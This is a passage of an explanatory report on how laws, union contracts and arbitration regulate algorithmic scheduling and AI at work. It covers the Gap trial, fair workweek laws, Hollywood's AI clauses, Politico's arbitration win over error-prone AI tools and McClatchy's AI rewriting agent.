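Gap let Williams and colleagues test whether steadier schedules would hurt its business. The trial ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago. Nineteen stores adopted new practices and nine did not. Three of the 19 were included because they had taken part in a pilot, and the researchers assigned the other 25 stores at random.

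Managers in the 19 stores tried to standardise shift times and give each person a more regular pattern. They offered a core group a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week, and staff could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager. Thirteen of the stores also received extra staff at times when the researchers calculated that this would raise sales. The stores kept using the scheduling software, but managers usually overrode some or all of its rota.

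Sales per hour of labour rose by 5 per cent. In its 2018 report, the team also estimated that median sales rose by 7 per cent, worth $2.9 million over 35 weeks, while the extra staff cost about $31,200. The team later estimated a sales increase of only 3.3 per cent, keeping every store in its assigned group whether or not it followed the programme. The rest of the productivity gain came from using 1.8 per cent less labour. Experienced staff became less likely to leave, which probably helped sales.

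Workers gained less than Gap did. A part-timer with 16 shifts a month could expect nearly ten of them at the same time of day, instead of about nine. The share of shifts that started or ended at least 15 minutes off the posted time, including changes workers asked for, fell from 46 to 41 per cent. The 77 people with the soft guarantee went from 21 hours a week to 26, but average hours across all staff did not rise. At the programme's peak, staff in the 19 stores worked 90 minutes a week less than those in the other nine, although about half of part-timers wanted more hours.

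The trial did not measure the effect of longer notice, because Gap had introduced two weeks' notice and abolished on-call shifts in all its American stores just before it began. It did show that longer notice was feasible. Many managers had doubted they could plan that far ahead, yet they posted nearly 90 per cent of rotas on time. Gap nevertheless cut the notice period to ten days when the study ended.

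### Fair workweek laws

San Francisco brought in the first "fair workweek" law in 2015. Seattle, Emeryville, Berkeley, Los Angeles, New York City, Philadelphia, Chicago, Evanston and the state of Oregon have followed. The laws mainly cover large retail and restaurant chains, though some extend to warehouses, hospitals or factories. They apply whether a program or a person wrote the rota.

Scheduling laws generally require employers to post schedules two weeks ahead and pay extra for later changes. Most also let workers refuse a shift that starts too soon after their last one, and many require employers to offer extra hours to current staff before hiring anyone new.

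| Law | Notice | Extra pay if the employer moves a shift | Extra pay if it cancels or shortens a shift | Rest between shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 14 days | 1 to 4 hours' pay | 1 to 4 hours' pay | No rule |
| Seattle | 14 days | 1 hour's pay | Half pay for lost hours | 10 hours, or time and a half |
| New York City, fast food | 14 days | $10 to $15 | $20 to $75 | 11 hours, or $100 |
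| Philadelphia | 14 days | 1 hour's pay | Half pay for lost hours | 9 hours, or $40 |

In Seattle, the part-timer in the example would receive $33.75 for the cancelled shift, $15 for the moved one and $7.50 for the hour cut from the third. The week's pay would rise from $112.50 to $168.75, still $26.25 less than the pay for the original rota. The employer would pay $22.50 for each hour worked, which gives it a reason to plan better, but also to schedule fewer hours so that it has fewer to cancel.

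Since 2021, New York's fast-food law has required employers to give staff regular schedules and barred them from cutting a worker's hours by more than 15 per cent without consent or a genuine economic reason.

### Effects on notice, hours and jobs

*Fair Workweek laws in the US* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026) is the largest evaluation of these laws. It uses a survey of 87,123 workers at 217 chains between 2017 and 2023 to compare changes in Seattle, Oregon, New York, Philadelphia and Chicago with changes at similar employers elsewhere. The laws raised the share of workers with two weeks' notice by 13 percentage points, from a starting level of 45 per cent. They cut the share working clopenings (a closing shift followed by an opening shift the next day) by 8 points. They also led to a fall of about 7 points in the share whose shifts were moved, although this result was less robust.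 Cancelled and on-call shifts did not clearly become rarer.

Notice of schedules improved by 25 points in New York but by only about 5 in Philadelphia. Schneider and colleagues suspect that enforcement explains the difference, but they have no direct measure of enforcement. Most cities wait for workers to complain, and checking a complaint means comparing rotas with time-clock records. New York has won the largest settlements. In December 2025 Starbucks agreed to pay about $39 million, most of it to more than 15,000 workers, to settle the city's claims that it had broken the law.

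Two smaller studies looked at workers' lives outside the job. Harknett, Schneider and a colleague compared 754 workers in Seattle with 5,394 in other cities. They found that the share of Seattle workers sleeping well rose by 11 percentage points and the share facing material hardship fell by 10, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Improving health and economic security reducing work schedule uncertainty*. But they had little data from before the law, so trends in Seattle may already have differed from those in the other cities. In Emeryville, a small city next to Oakland, researchers surveyed 96 parents of young children about their daily schedules. The law made a schedule change on any given day 4 percentage points less likely, and covered parents had less trouble sleeping. They worked fewer but longer days, and their weekly hours hardly changed.

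Employers have long argued that fair workweek laws raise labour costs and lead to lower wages, smaller benefits or less hiring (Maurer, 2026, *Study Finds Fair Workweek Laws Improve Schedule Predictability*). Schneider and colleagues found no fall in wages or benefits. Usual hours fell by 0.4 a week, a change too small to distinguish from no change. Separate studies found no overall loss of jobs in New York's fast-food industry or in Oregon's shops, although some Oregon estimates showed women losing jobs and hours while men gained them.

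The economist Aaron Yelowitz reached a less favourable conclusion in 2022, estimating that laws in four places raised part-time work by 9 percentage points, mostly among people who wanted full-time jobs. He had to assume that people worked in the city where they lived, which misclassifies many commuters. Records from three retail chains showed no fall in hours, but 12 per cent less hiring in Philadelphia. Companies may well hire fewer people if they have to offer spare hours to their current staff first.

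Fair workweek laws that require employers to offer extra hours to current staff before hiring have had little visible effect on whether they do so. Lambert, Henly and colleagues (2025), in *How are Municipal Level Fair Workweek Laws Playing Out on the Ground*, surveyed 1,781 workers in and around Chicago, Seattle and New York. Most said their employer offered them more hours before hiring, but this was just as common outside the cities as inside. The rule is also easy to satisfy. In Los Angeles, the employer may pin up a notice of the extra work, and staff have only 72 hours to claim it.

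The records from the three chains also showed that workers' days and start times stayed as irregular as before, although workers learned their schedules sooner. The part-timer in the example would know about a 13-hour week two weeks ahead, but would still earn only $195 that week.

### Guaranteed hours in union contracts

A collective agreement can set a minimum number of hours. In 2022 the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW) won a contract with large supermarket chains in Southern California that raised the guaranteed week for eligible part-timers from 24 hours to 28. At $15 an hour, even the old guarantee would have given the Gap worker at least $360 a week, more than the worker earned in any of the four weeks. The contract's guarantee is also enforceable through grievance arbitration, unlike Gap's soft guarantee.

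Guaranteeing hours reduces an employer's flexibility. A store with 280 part-time hours to fill can employ about 15 people who average 18 hours each, or ten with a 28-hour guarantee. With ten, it provides about five fewer jobs and has fewer people to call on when someone is ill or the shop is busy.

American employers generally have to negotiate with a workplace's union before letting a program assign shifts, so the union can also bargain over the software. The Gap trial suggests useful demands, such as basing each week's schedule on the previous week's and letting managers override the program without penalty.

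PYMNTS's *Retail AI Becomes a Bargaining Issue as it Reshapes Store Work* (2026) describes AI that affects how retailers hire, schedule, monitor and discipline staff. But no American strike or arbitration in 2025 or 2026 appears to have been mainly about AI scheduling. Starbucks baristas who went on strike in November 2025 wanted higher pay, better hours and better staffing, but software was not their main complaint.

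Hotel workers have organised around technology for longer. Their union, UNITE HERE, began a national programme in 2018 and wants workers involved in developing and introducing new systems, according to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute's *Lifting Up Worker Voice on Technology*.

Retail contracts that mention AI may not cover scheduling. In October 2026, seven UFCW members at Solid State Books in Washington, D.C., approved a contract that lets AI enhance their work but not replace or displace human labour, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*. That wording should stop the shop from replacing a bookseller with a chatbot, but it would not clearly stop scheduling software from giving the bookseller 22 hours one week and 13 the next, unless an arbitrator counted lost hours as displacement.

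## Hollywood writers and actors: limits on AI scripts and performers

Hollywood's writers, actors and directors have far more detailed AI clauses than the booksellers in Washington. They won the first of these clauses in 2023 and extended them in 2026. Their unions negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the big studios and streaming services. Each agreement covers hundreds of production companies, so Hollywood comes closer to sectoral bargaining than most American industries do.

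None of the agreements bans AI. Most of the clauses either stop a studio from saving money by using AI in place of a person or require that person's consent.

### The 2023 strikes

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), two unions that negotiate together, asked for a contract under which AI could not write or rewrite scripts, studios could not use its output as source material, and nobody could train AI on scripts written under the contract. In a table dated 1 May 2023, the day before the strike, the WGA (2023) recorded that the studios had rejected all three rules and offered annual meetings about new technology. AI was only one of many disagreements. The WGA valued all its demands at about $429 million a year and the studios' offer at $86 million. The strike lasted until the two sides reached a tentative agreement on 24 September, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*.

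The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck from 14 July to 9 November 2023. It wanted studios to get actors' consent and pay them before using digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of their voices or likenesses. The union said the studios had proposed to scan background actors, pay them for one day and reuse the scans for ever. The AMPTP, which bargains for the studios, denied this. It said its proposal limited each replica to the film for which the actor was hired, and that any other use would need consent and further payment.

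Studios have traditionally resisted contract terms for technology that nobody yet uses, and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* attributes the 2023 deadlock over AI to that resistance. A rule written too early can block a useful tool, and unions rarely agree to remove rules. But if a union waits until studios have adopted a technology, they may no longer need its members' work, so a strike would put no pressure on them.

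### The writers' AI clauses

The settlement added an article on generative AI to the writers' contract. The text published by the WGA (2023) defines generative AI as AI that learns patterns from data and produces content, and gives ChatGPT as an example. The definition excludes the older software used for visual effects.

The contract sets pay and credit for "literary material", which includes scripts, stories and outlines. The studios agreed that AI is not a person, so it cannot be a "writer" and its output cannot be literary material. AI therefore cannot receive a writing credit or a share of the money that comes with one. This is less than the union had asked for, because a studio may still use AI to generate as many drafts as it likes. The article governs what happens when the studio gives one of those drafts to a writer.

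A studio may not require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write script material as a condition of employment, but it may require other programs, such as a plagiarism checker. Writers who want to use AI need the studio's consent and must follow its policies. The studio can refuse, for instance because AI text might weaken its copyright, since American law protects only human authorship. The ban on requiring AI is hard to enforce when a studio hires for its next project, because the studio can choose writers who use AI and a writer who was passed over would struggle to prove why.

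The studio must also disclose AI-generated material, but this duty is narrower than the union describes. According to the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page for members, a company must tell writers if anything it gives them is AI-generated or incorporates AI-generated material. The contract requires disclosure when the studio gives a writer unpublished AI text and instructs the writer to base a script on it. Another clause treats a script as human work if its writer used AI with the studio's consent. If the studio later hires someone else to rewrite that script, the disclosure clause does not clearly require it to tell the second writer that the first used AI.

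### A writer handed an AI draft

The contract gives the example of a studio that has a program write a screenplay for a film with a budget of at least $5 million, then hands the draft and nothing else to a writer to rewrite. The studio must pay the writer the minimum for a full screenplay, plus an extra amount that applies when the writer has no assigned material to work from. The figures below come from the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) and apply until 1 May 2027.

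| | If the AI draft counted as a script | Under the AI clause |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's minimum fee | $46,152, for a rewrite | $126,899 ($103,822 for a screenplay plus $23,077) |
| Studio's pension, health and parental-leave contributions (27.75%) | $12,807 | $35,214 |
| Studio's total cost | $58,959 | $162,113 |
| Can the AI draft be source material? | Possibly | No |

The clause raises the fee by $80,747, to what the studio would owe for an original screenplay without a treatment (a preliminary outline). The 2026 agreement created a higher rate of $57,500 for a "page-one rewrite", which replaces substantially all of an existing script. That rate is still less than half of what the writer gets under the clause, and it applies only if the writer's contract uses that phrase.

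The higher fee also affects health insurance. Writers qualify for a year's coverage by earning a set amount, which was $46,759 in July 2025, according to the WGA's summary of the 2026 deal. Someone whose only job that year was a rewrite at the minimum rate would fall about $600 short.

The writer may also be entitled to a paid revision. A studio that pays 225 per cent of the minimum or less for a first draft must hire the same writer to revise it, for at least another $46,152. The contract's example does not include this payment, but the rule would apply if the writer counts as the author of the first draft, as the union maintains.

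Credited film writers later share 1.2 per cent of the distributor's receipts from television and streaming, or $120,000 on receipts of $10 million. Because the AI draft cannot be source material, it does not affect the writer's credit. The studio also cannot use the draft to deny the writer "separated rights", which the writer of an original story keeps and can include payments for sequels. If the studio hires a second writer to revise the script, that person receives an ordinary rewrite fee, and the first writer's version counts when the union decides who gets credit.

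A studio therefore cannot pay a writer on minimum pay less because an AI draft exists. Well-known writers negotiate fees far above the minimum, and a studio can still offer one of them $250,000 instead of $400,000 because a draft already exists. The clause also covers only AI text that has not been "previously published or exploited". A studio could try to avoid it by publishing an AI story online and then hiring someone to adapt it. The studios promised not to publish AI text to evade the clause, but to enforce that promise the union would have to prove the studio's motive.

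A studio that films an AI script without hiring any writer owes nothing under these rules. The main deterrents are the quality of the script and doubt over whether the studio could own the copyright.

### Scripts as training data

In 2023 the writers did not win the ban they sought on training AI with their scripts. Studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so most writers cannot stop a studio from licensing them. The two sides agreed only that each kept its legal rights. Some television writers retain certain rights in their work, and they or the union can still argue that training an AI system infringes those rights. The studios also agreed to meet the union at least twice a year, on request, to discuss how they use AI, up from the annual meetings they had offered before the strike.

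The 2026 agreement runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. It requires studios to notify the union in writing if they license scripts to train an AI system (WGA, 2026). The duty applies only if the studio is paid, the licensee is not an affiliate, and the system is commercial, open to the public and meant to create new outputs. A studio that trains an in-house model on the same scripts, or licenses them to a sister company, does not have to give notice. The clause does not cover developers who copy scripts without a licence.

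After receiving notice, the union can ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The studio can insist on a confidentiality agreement. It has to attend the meeting, but it can refuse to pay the writers, and the licence continues. An arbitrator could presumably order a studio to send a missing notice, but the clause provides no basis for setting a payment. The clause also sets no deadline for the notice. The duty arises when the studio "grants a license", so the union may learn of a deal only once it is done. Journalists at Politico have a notice clause with a fixed period.

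The clause lets the union learn whether studios are selling scripts, and perhaps for how much, which would help it frame a demand in 2030. It also preserves both sides' rights under the National Labor Relations Act, so the union could argue that payment for AI training is a mandatory subject of bargaining. The studios can reply that they own the scripts and have already paid for them.

Outside the contract, the union has concentrated on AI developers. In December 2024 it wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney and Netflix, urging them to stop the theft of writers' work. Written By, the union's magazine, repeated the call for studios to "come off the sidelines". Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, but over their own copyrights. The union has also filed briefs supporting publishers in two copyright cases, including the New York Times's suit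 against Microsoft and OpenAI. A win for the publishers would help the studios first, because they own the scripts. It would help writers only if the unions could bargain for a share.

### Consent and pay for digital replicas

Since 2023 a studio has needed an actor's consent to make and use a digital replica, with some exceptions, and has had to describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms. If the studio uses the replica in the film for which it hired the actor, it pays for the days the actor would have needed to perform the scenes in person. An actor on $2,000 a day would get $6,000 for scenes that would have taken three days. The studio saves on sets and scheduling but not on the actor's pay, although it estimates the number of days itself. To use the replica in another film, it must get new consent and negotiate a price.

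The actors' 2026 agreement, which runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, mostly closes gaps in these rules. Its terms appear in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The agreement confirms that the same protections apply to replicas built from ordinary footage, without scanning the actor. It also narrows an exception that lets a studio alter a performance without further consent if the result stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". Only a script that the actor received by the last day of performing the scene now counts, so a studio cannot rewrite the script after filming and claim that the altered scene matches it.

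Some replicas come from elsewhere, such as one an actor had made privately. The old contract required consent for their use but set no minimum fee. Studios must now pay at least the daily minimum for actors, plus residuals (payments for reuse) wherever a human performance would have earned them. Studios will also need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language, but only for productions that begin filming on or after 1 July 2027.

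Two of the changes concern bargaining power. The first bars studios from using a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work. Without that rule, a studio could have finished a film with replicas of striking actors, and the strike would have cost it less. The second requires a studio to have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone. The studio need not volunteer the reason, so an actor has to ask, perhaps while hoping to be hired. Consent means less when an actor could lose the part by refusing, and the agreement only partly addresses that.

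### Synthetic performers

A replica copies a real actor, who can refuse consent or ask for money, but with a fully synthetic performer there is no such person. Actors became alarmed about synthetic performers in 2025, when the AI-generated "actress" Tilly Norwood attracted wide publicity.

SAG-AFTRA was expected to propose a "Tilly Tax", under which studios that used a synthetic performer would pay into a fund what a human would have earned in the role. Studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP would not consider it because the use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. In the agreement the two sides reached instead, producers declared that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or programme. A producer who wants to use one must notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule.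 If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages beyond what a human actor would have earned.

The possibility of damages larger than the actor's fee matters a good deal. Suppose casting an actor would cost $50,000 and an AI performer costs $5,000. If a studio expected to lose half of such arbitrations and pay only the actor's fee when it lost, the AI performer would cost $30,000 on average, still less than the actor. The AI performer would cost more than the actor only if the studio expected to pay over $90,000 when it lost. The Tilly Tax would have raised the AI performer's cost to $55,000 every time, without the union having to win a case. A fair objection to the tax is that it would also have applied to uses that no human could perform.

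Neither side defined "significant additional value", so a studio might argue that a cheaper performer adds value by freeing money for better effects. The wording favours the union, since the value has to go to the film rather than the budget, but an arbitrator could disagree. The summary tightens the test by requiring the producer to show that the synthetic performer adds value compared with a digital replica as well as with a live actor. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that the two technologies can do nearly the same things. A producer who says a stunt is too dangerous for a person would therefore have to explain why a replica of a union member, who would consent and be paid, could not perform it.

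Crabtree-Ireland also defended the vagueness, saying studios will hesitate if they cannot predict an arbitrator's decision. He said the process should take about a month, which a producer would have to build into the filming schedule. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, said the arrangement lets the two sides work out rules on real projects and write firmer ones into the next contract. Both points are plausible, but uncertainty can also deter the union, which has to pay for an arbitration it might lose, and a loss would set an example for other studios.

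The definition of a synthetic performer also leaves gaps. It covers a digital character that gives the clear impression of being a real person, in a role the producer has hired nobody to play. It excludes characters with a human voice, so a studio could generate a character's face and body and hire only a voice actor without the definition applying.

The agreement does not give the union a veto. Welk reports in *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections* that some actors regard anything short of a complete ban as a failure. A ban would have been hard to win from studios that were already experimenting with the technology. After members approved the deal, Crabtree-Ireland said it would keep synthetic performers the exception in the industry.

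### Directors

The Directors Guild of America (DGA) did not strike in 2023 and was the first Hollywood union to reach a deal on AI that year. Under a side letter to its contract, studios may not delegate members' work to generative AI. The union and the studios renewed the side letter in June 2026, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. The new agreement also gives directors control over any AI-generated footage made for their projects and requires studios to disclose planned uses of AI while negotiating a director's employment.

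The Miami Herald reported that directors will also get notice if a studio licenses their work to train generative AI, and that employers will pay for a programme to improve directors' AI skills. Directors are in a stronger position than most actors because every production needs a director, even if it generates its footage with AI. A rule that a human director must control AI footage protects the director's job but not the jobs of the camera crew or background actors whom the footage might replace.

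### Four-year contracts and low turnout

All three unions accepted four-year agreements instead of the usual three-year ones, according to the Associated Press' *Hollywood directors reach tentative 4-year deal with studios and streamers* (2026). The WGA's contract text lists the longer term as the producers' first proposal. Under the usual no-strike promise, writers probably can't strike over AI before May 2030, and actors and directors probably can't before July 2030. That is a long time in AI, given that ChatGPT was only five months old when the writers went on strike in 2023.

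The unions reply that members needed other things more. The writers' health fund was running short, partly because there was less work, and the deal is projected to bring it $280 million in new money from the companies. Christopher Nolan, the DGA's president, called the four-year term "both appropriate and necessary" for stability while the industry was shrinking. SAG-AFTRA's agreement also lets it bargain over synthetic performers as cases arise, while the WGA has meetings with the studios that cannot change the contract.

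Members approved the deals by large margins. Writers voted 4,282 to 456 in favour, the WGA (2026) announced on 24 April. Among actors, 91.42 per cent voted yes, but only 19.25 per cent of members returned a ballot, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, so fewer than 18 per cent of those eligible voted for the agreement. In 2023, after the strike, actors' turnout was 38 per cent, and 78 per cent of those who voted said yes. The number of writers voting also fell, from 8,525 in 2023 to 4,738.

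Low turnout does not show that members opposed the AI terms, because votes on deals reached without a strike tend to attract less interest and many SAG-AFTRA members rarely work under this contract. A yes vote does not show approval of the AI terms in particular either, since members voted on pay, pensions and health insurance in the same ballot. The result mattered to the studios mainly because it settled the contract. The AMPTP welcomed the writers' and actors' deals as "practical solutions" that support the industry's long-term stability.

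Few public disputes have tested these clauses. The WGA's list of its actions on AI, updated on 13 November 2026, includes court briefs, letters and endorsements of bills, but no grievance against a studio. Studios may be complying, writers may be unable to tell when a studio has given them AI text, or grievances may have been settled privately. No arbitrator appears to have ruled on "significant additional value".

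In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in the video game *Fortnite*, which falls under a different agreement. The charge was against Llama Productions, a subsidiary of Epic Games. The family of the late James Earl Jones, who voiced Vader in the films, had agreed to the use. The union argued that the company had replaced the work of actors who had been imitating the voice in games, without giving notice or bargaining.

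## Politico: enforcing a notice clause

Journalists at Politico were among the first American workers to win a grievance arbitration over an AI clause. Politico is a political news site owned by the German publisher Axel Springer. In 2021 its American journalists and those of its sister title E&E News, which covers energy and the environment, formed the PEN Guild, which now represents about 225 people. The PEN Guild is part of the NewsGuild, a union of some 27,000 journalists within the Communications Workers of America (CWA). The PEN Guild's first contract took 20 months to negotiate and covers three years from 2024, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*.

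### What the contract requires

The contract requires Politico to give the union 60 days' notice of any new AI tool that would "materially and substantively" affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs, and to bargain over it in good faith.

Another clause applies when "Politico or its employees" use AI to help with newsgathering, which includes collecting, organising and recording information. Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists “AI” Shouldn’t Be Held To Any Sort Of Human* quotes the clause, under which such use must follow "Politico's standards of journalistic ethics and involve human oversight". The contract also provides extra severance for journalists who lose their jobs because of AI.

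Like the statutory duty to bargain, the notice clause can delay a tool but probably cannot stop it. The oversight clause limits how Politico can use AI for as long as the contract lasts.

### Live Summaries and Report-Builder

In August 2024, during the Democratic National Convention, Politico's home page began showing Live Summaries, AI-written accounts of the latest events. Staff had one hour's warning, Landymore reports in *Politico's Owner Is Embarrassing Its Journalists With Garbled AI Slop*. Politico used the feature again for the vice-presidential debate that autumn. The tool invented quotations, misspelled names and used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars. Politico removed the errors without publishing the corrections its own rules require.

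In March 2025 Politico launched the Capitol AI Report-Builder, developed with the company CapitolAI. Subscribers to Politico Pro could ask it about a policy subject and get a report of about 500 words, with a headline and citations to Politico's articles. According to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025), the tool wrote that Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, was still law, and made up lobbying causes for groups that do not exist. Ariel Wittenberg, who chairs the PEN Guild, asked it about President Biden's oil policies and received a report that listed only Donald Trump's policies.

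The union began filing grievances in August 2024. It later dated the dispute over both products to that month in its announcements, but the complaint about Report-Builder must have come later, since subscribers did not yet have the tool. Management did not resolve the grievances, and the case went to an arbitration hearing on 11 July 2025.

### Politico's defences

Politico argued that Live Summaries did not change anyone's job. Workers told Reiber (2025), whose article *AI in Court* is sympathetic to the union, that managers had called the summaries "just transcripts" and pointed out that reporters do not transcribe things. If the arbitrator had accepted this, Politico would not have owed 60 days' notice, because the clause applies only to tools that materially affect duties or could lead to layoffs.

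This argument has some merit, since nobody appears to have lost a job to the tool. But deciding what mattered at a convention and summarising it for the home page is journalists' work, even if no particular reporter was assigned to it. The arbitrator found that the summaries appeared in the most prominent part of the home page, outside the normal publishing system and without human editing. He concluded that Politico should have given notice and bargained.

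Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, defended Report-Builder by testifying that it sat "outside the newsroom", because product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its reports. He said newsroom standards therefore did not apply, according to Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*. "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article," he said, as quoted in MediaPost's *AI Fail*.

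Politico had signed a contract that went further than American law, which generally does not require employers to bargain over product design. A publisher has a legitimate interest in keeping its newsroom union out of decisions about every product it sells, but the oversight clause covers AI used by "Politico or its employees", so it does not obviously matter which department wrote the code. The reports also drew on journalists' bylined work and cited it. Schatz gave the lack of editorial review as a reason for exempting the tool, but that was what the union was complaining about.

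### The award and the settlement

On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken both clauses with both products. He described some of Report-Builder's output as "erroneous and even absurd", according to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) quotes him as writing that AI, "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

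That remark is about two tools Politico introduced, and language models have improved a great deal since then. More accurate tools might have embarrassed the company less, but Politico would still have owed the union notice and its readers a human check.

The union's summary of the award lists breaches of the contract but no order to withdraw either product. The two sides negotiated the remedy over the following six months. In May 2026 the union announced that Politico would shut down Report-Builder and not revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

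An arbitrator could have ordered much less, such as notice, bargaining and an editor to check the output. Politico may have decided Report-Builder was not worth keeping on those terms, because subscribers would have had to wait for someone to check each report.

The settlement came 21 months after the first grievance. Report-Builder was apparently available for about 14 of those months, including the six between the award and the settlement. Politico is known to have used Live Summaries for two events, both before the arbitrator heard any evidence.

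### Why other arbitrators can disagree

The award does not bind other arbitrators, although the union calls it a precedent. An arbitrator's authority comes from one contract, and the job is to decide what the parties to it agreed. Another union can cite the award, but its arbitrator is free to interpret even identical wording differently. The award carries more weight at Politico, because arbitrators are usually reluctant to revisit an earlier interpretation of the same clause between the same parties. But the contract expires in 2027, and Politico can then ask for looser wording.

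The following month, Bloomberg Law reported on an arbitrator's narrower reading of a notice clause. The transport company Transdev had promised to give the union's president any new bulletin or memorandum on policies or procedures ten days before putting it into effect. It then created a supervisory post without telling the union. The arbitrator, Richard Horn, held that a job is neither a policy nor a procedure, so the clause did not apply. An employer could make a similar argument about AI under an older clause that mentions only "equipment" or "procedures".

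### Notice clauses elsewhere

Las Vegas hotel and casino workers have some of the longest notice periods. The Culinary Workers Union, the local branch of UNITE HERE, won 180 days' notice of new technology in 2018. Its 2023 contracts with the largest casino companies provide up to six months' notice, and severance of $2,000 per year of service for workers who lose their jobs to technology. Long notice is relatively easy for a casino to give when the technology is a check-in kiosk or a kitchen robot, which it has to order and install anyway.

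At ZeniMax, a video-game company owned by Microsoft, the CWA reached an agreement on AI in December 2023, before the workers had their first full contract. Microsoft must notify the union and bargain before introducing certain AI systems, according to *Union Bargaining Tables Are Writing America's Workplace AI Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026). The CWA says other Microsoft contracts require notice when AI affects union members' work. That wording lacks the word "materially", which is in Politico's clause, so Microsoft would find it harder to argue that a change is too small to count.

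Some news organisations have agreed to give notice without specifying how far in advance. CWA (2026) describes one such contract at the digital publisher Ziff Davis, and the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) describes another at ABC News.

| Employer | When it must give notice | What happens next | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 60 days before a tool that materially affects duties or could cause layoffs | Good-faith bargaining | Human oversight, extra severance |
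| Las Vegas casinos | Up to six months before new technology that affects jobs | Retraining for affected workers | Severance of $2,000 per year of service |
| ZeniMax (Microsoft) | Before certain AI systems | Bargaining | Principle that AI should support workers |
| Ziff Davis | In advance, to a joint AI subcommittee | The subcommittee evaluates the plan | No layoffs or pay cuts because of generative AI, human editorial review |
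| ABC News | Before AI enters newsroom workflows | Bargaining over its impact, meetings twice a year | No layoffs of current staff because of generative AI |

Journalists at Ziff Davis and ABC have less certainty about timing than those at Politico, but their jobs are better protected. Politico can dismiss journalists because of AI if it follows the procedure and pays the severance.

The number of contracts with AI terms has grown quickly. NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* counted more than two dozen, a later CWA count reached 58, and Tsipursky put the total at roughly 85 to 90 in August 2026. These counts include both weak and strong terms. The New Republic's contract bars it from using AI to lay off staff, fill vacancies or cut pay. Technology staff at the New York Times struck for eight days and won a committee on generative AI that meets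 twice a year if the union asks.

Lisa Kresge of the Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley, has compiled an inventory of technology provisions from more than 500 union contracts in industries including health care, manufacturing, transport and government. Katie Malone, who interviewed Kresge for the news site Technical.ly, reports that many agreements still refer only to "technology", but that newer ones increasingly name generative AI or algorithmic decisions. Besides notice, unions have won retraining, limits on surveillance, information about how systems work, and human oversight of decisions on safety or discipline. Some contracts protect workers from blame for a system's errors, or stop the employer from turning productivity gains into heavier workloads.

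Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,634 union members in early 2025. Thirty-eight per cent said their contract had at least one term on automated management or surveillance. The most common, reported by 23 per cent, was a requirement to give notice. But 42 per cent did not know whether their contract had any such terms. This matters for enforcement because a union often depends on its members to spot technology that an employer has introduced without telling the union.

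### McClatchy's rewriting tool

McClatchy, which owns about 30 American newsrooms, is in a dispute similar to Politico's. Its "content scaling agent" runs on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and rewrites reporters' articles for particular audiences, often under the original reporter's byline. Similar experiments had already surprised staff. At the Tacoma News Tribune, journalists found a subtly rewritten copy of a colleague's story on their own website, about a dog in a motorcycle sidecar, according to CJR's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026).

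By April 2026, unions at the Miami Herald, Sacramento Bee, Kansas City Star and Idaho Statesman, and another representing several newsrooms in Washington State, had filed grievances against McClatchy. According to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026), they say the company broke contract terms that require advance notice of major technological changes. No arbitration award in these cases appears to be public.

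McClatchy could argue that the tool only repackages articles the company already owns and doesn't change reporters' duties, which is similar to Politico's argument about transcripts. The unions can answer that the tool affects reporters' reputations and perhaps their standing at work. Bryan Clark of the Idaho NewsGuild said reporters worry that if they keep their names off the AI versions, they will fall behind in page views, which managers track. The grievances also depend on whether the change is "major", a word that Politico's clause does not use.

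Because McClatchy bargains with each regional union separately, bylines on articles made with the same AI tool differ between cities. At the Sacramento Bee, whose contract gained AI terms in February 2026, reporters withhold their names from the tool's output. The Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania has no union, and its AI-assisted articles carry the reporter's name with a note about AI. Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, has said the company will use bylines wherever a contract does not prohibit it. She told staff that the articles were the product of their work and that "to let AI have credit hurts my heart".

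In separate talks in the Pacific Northwest, the union proposed that AI-generated content should always have human direction and editorial review. McClatchy crossed out the sentence and suggested limiting the rule to content "substantially" created by AI. Under that wording, an arbitrator would have to decide how much of an article AI had written to determine whether the rule applied.

### Whether 60 days is too long

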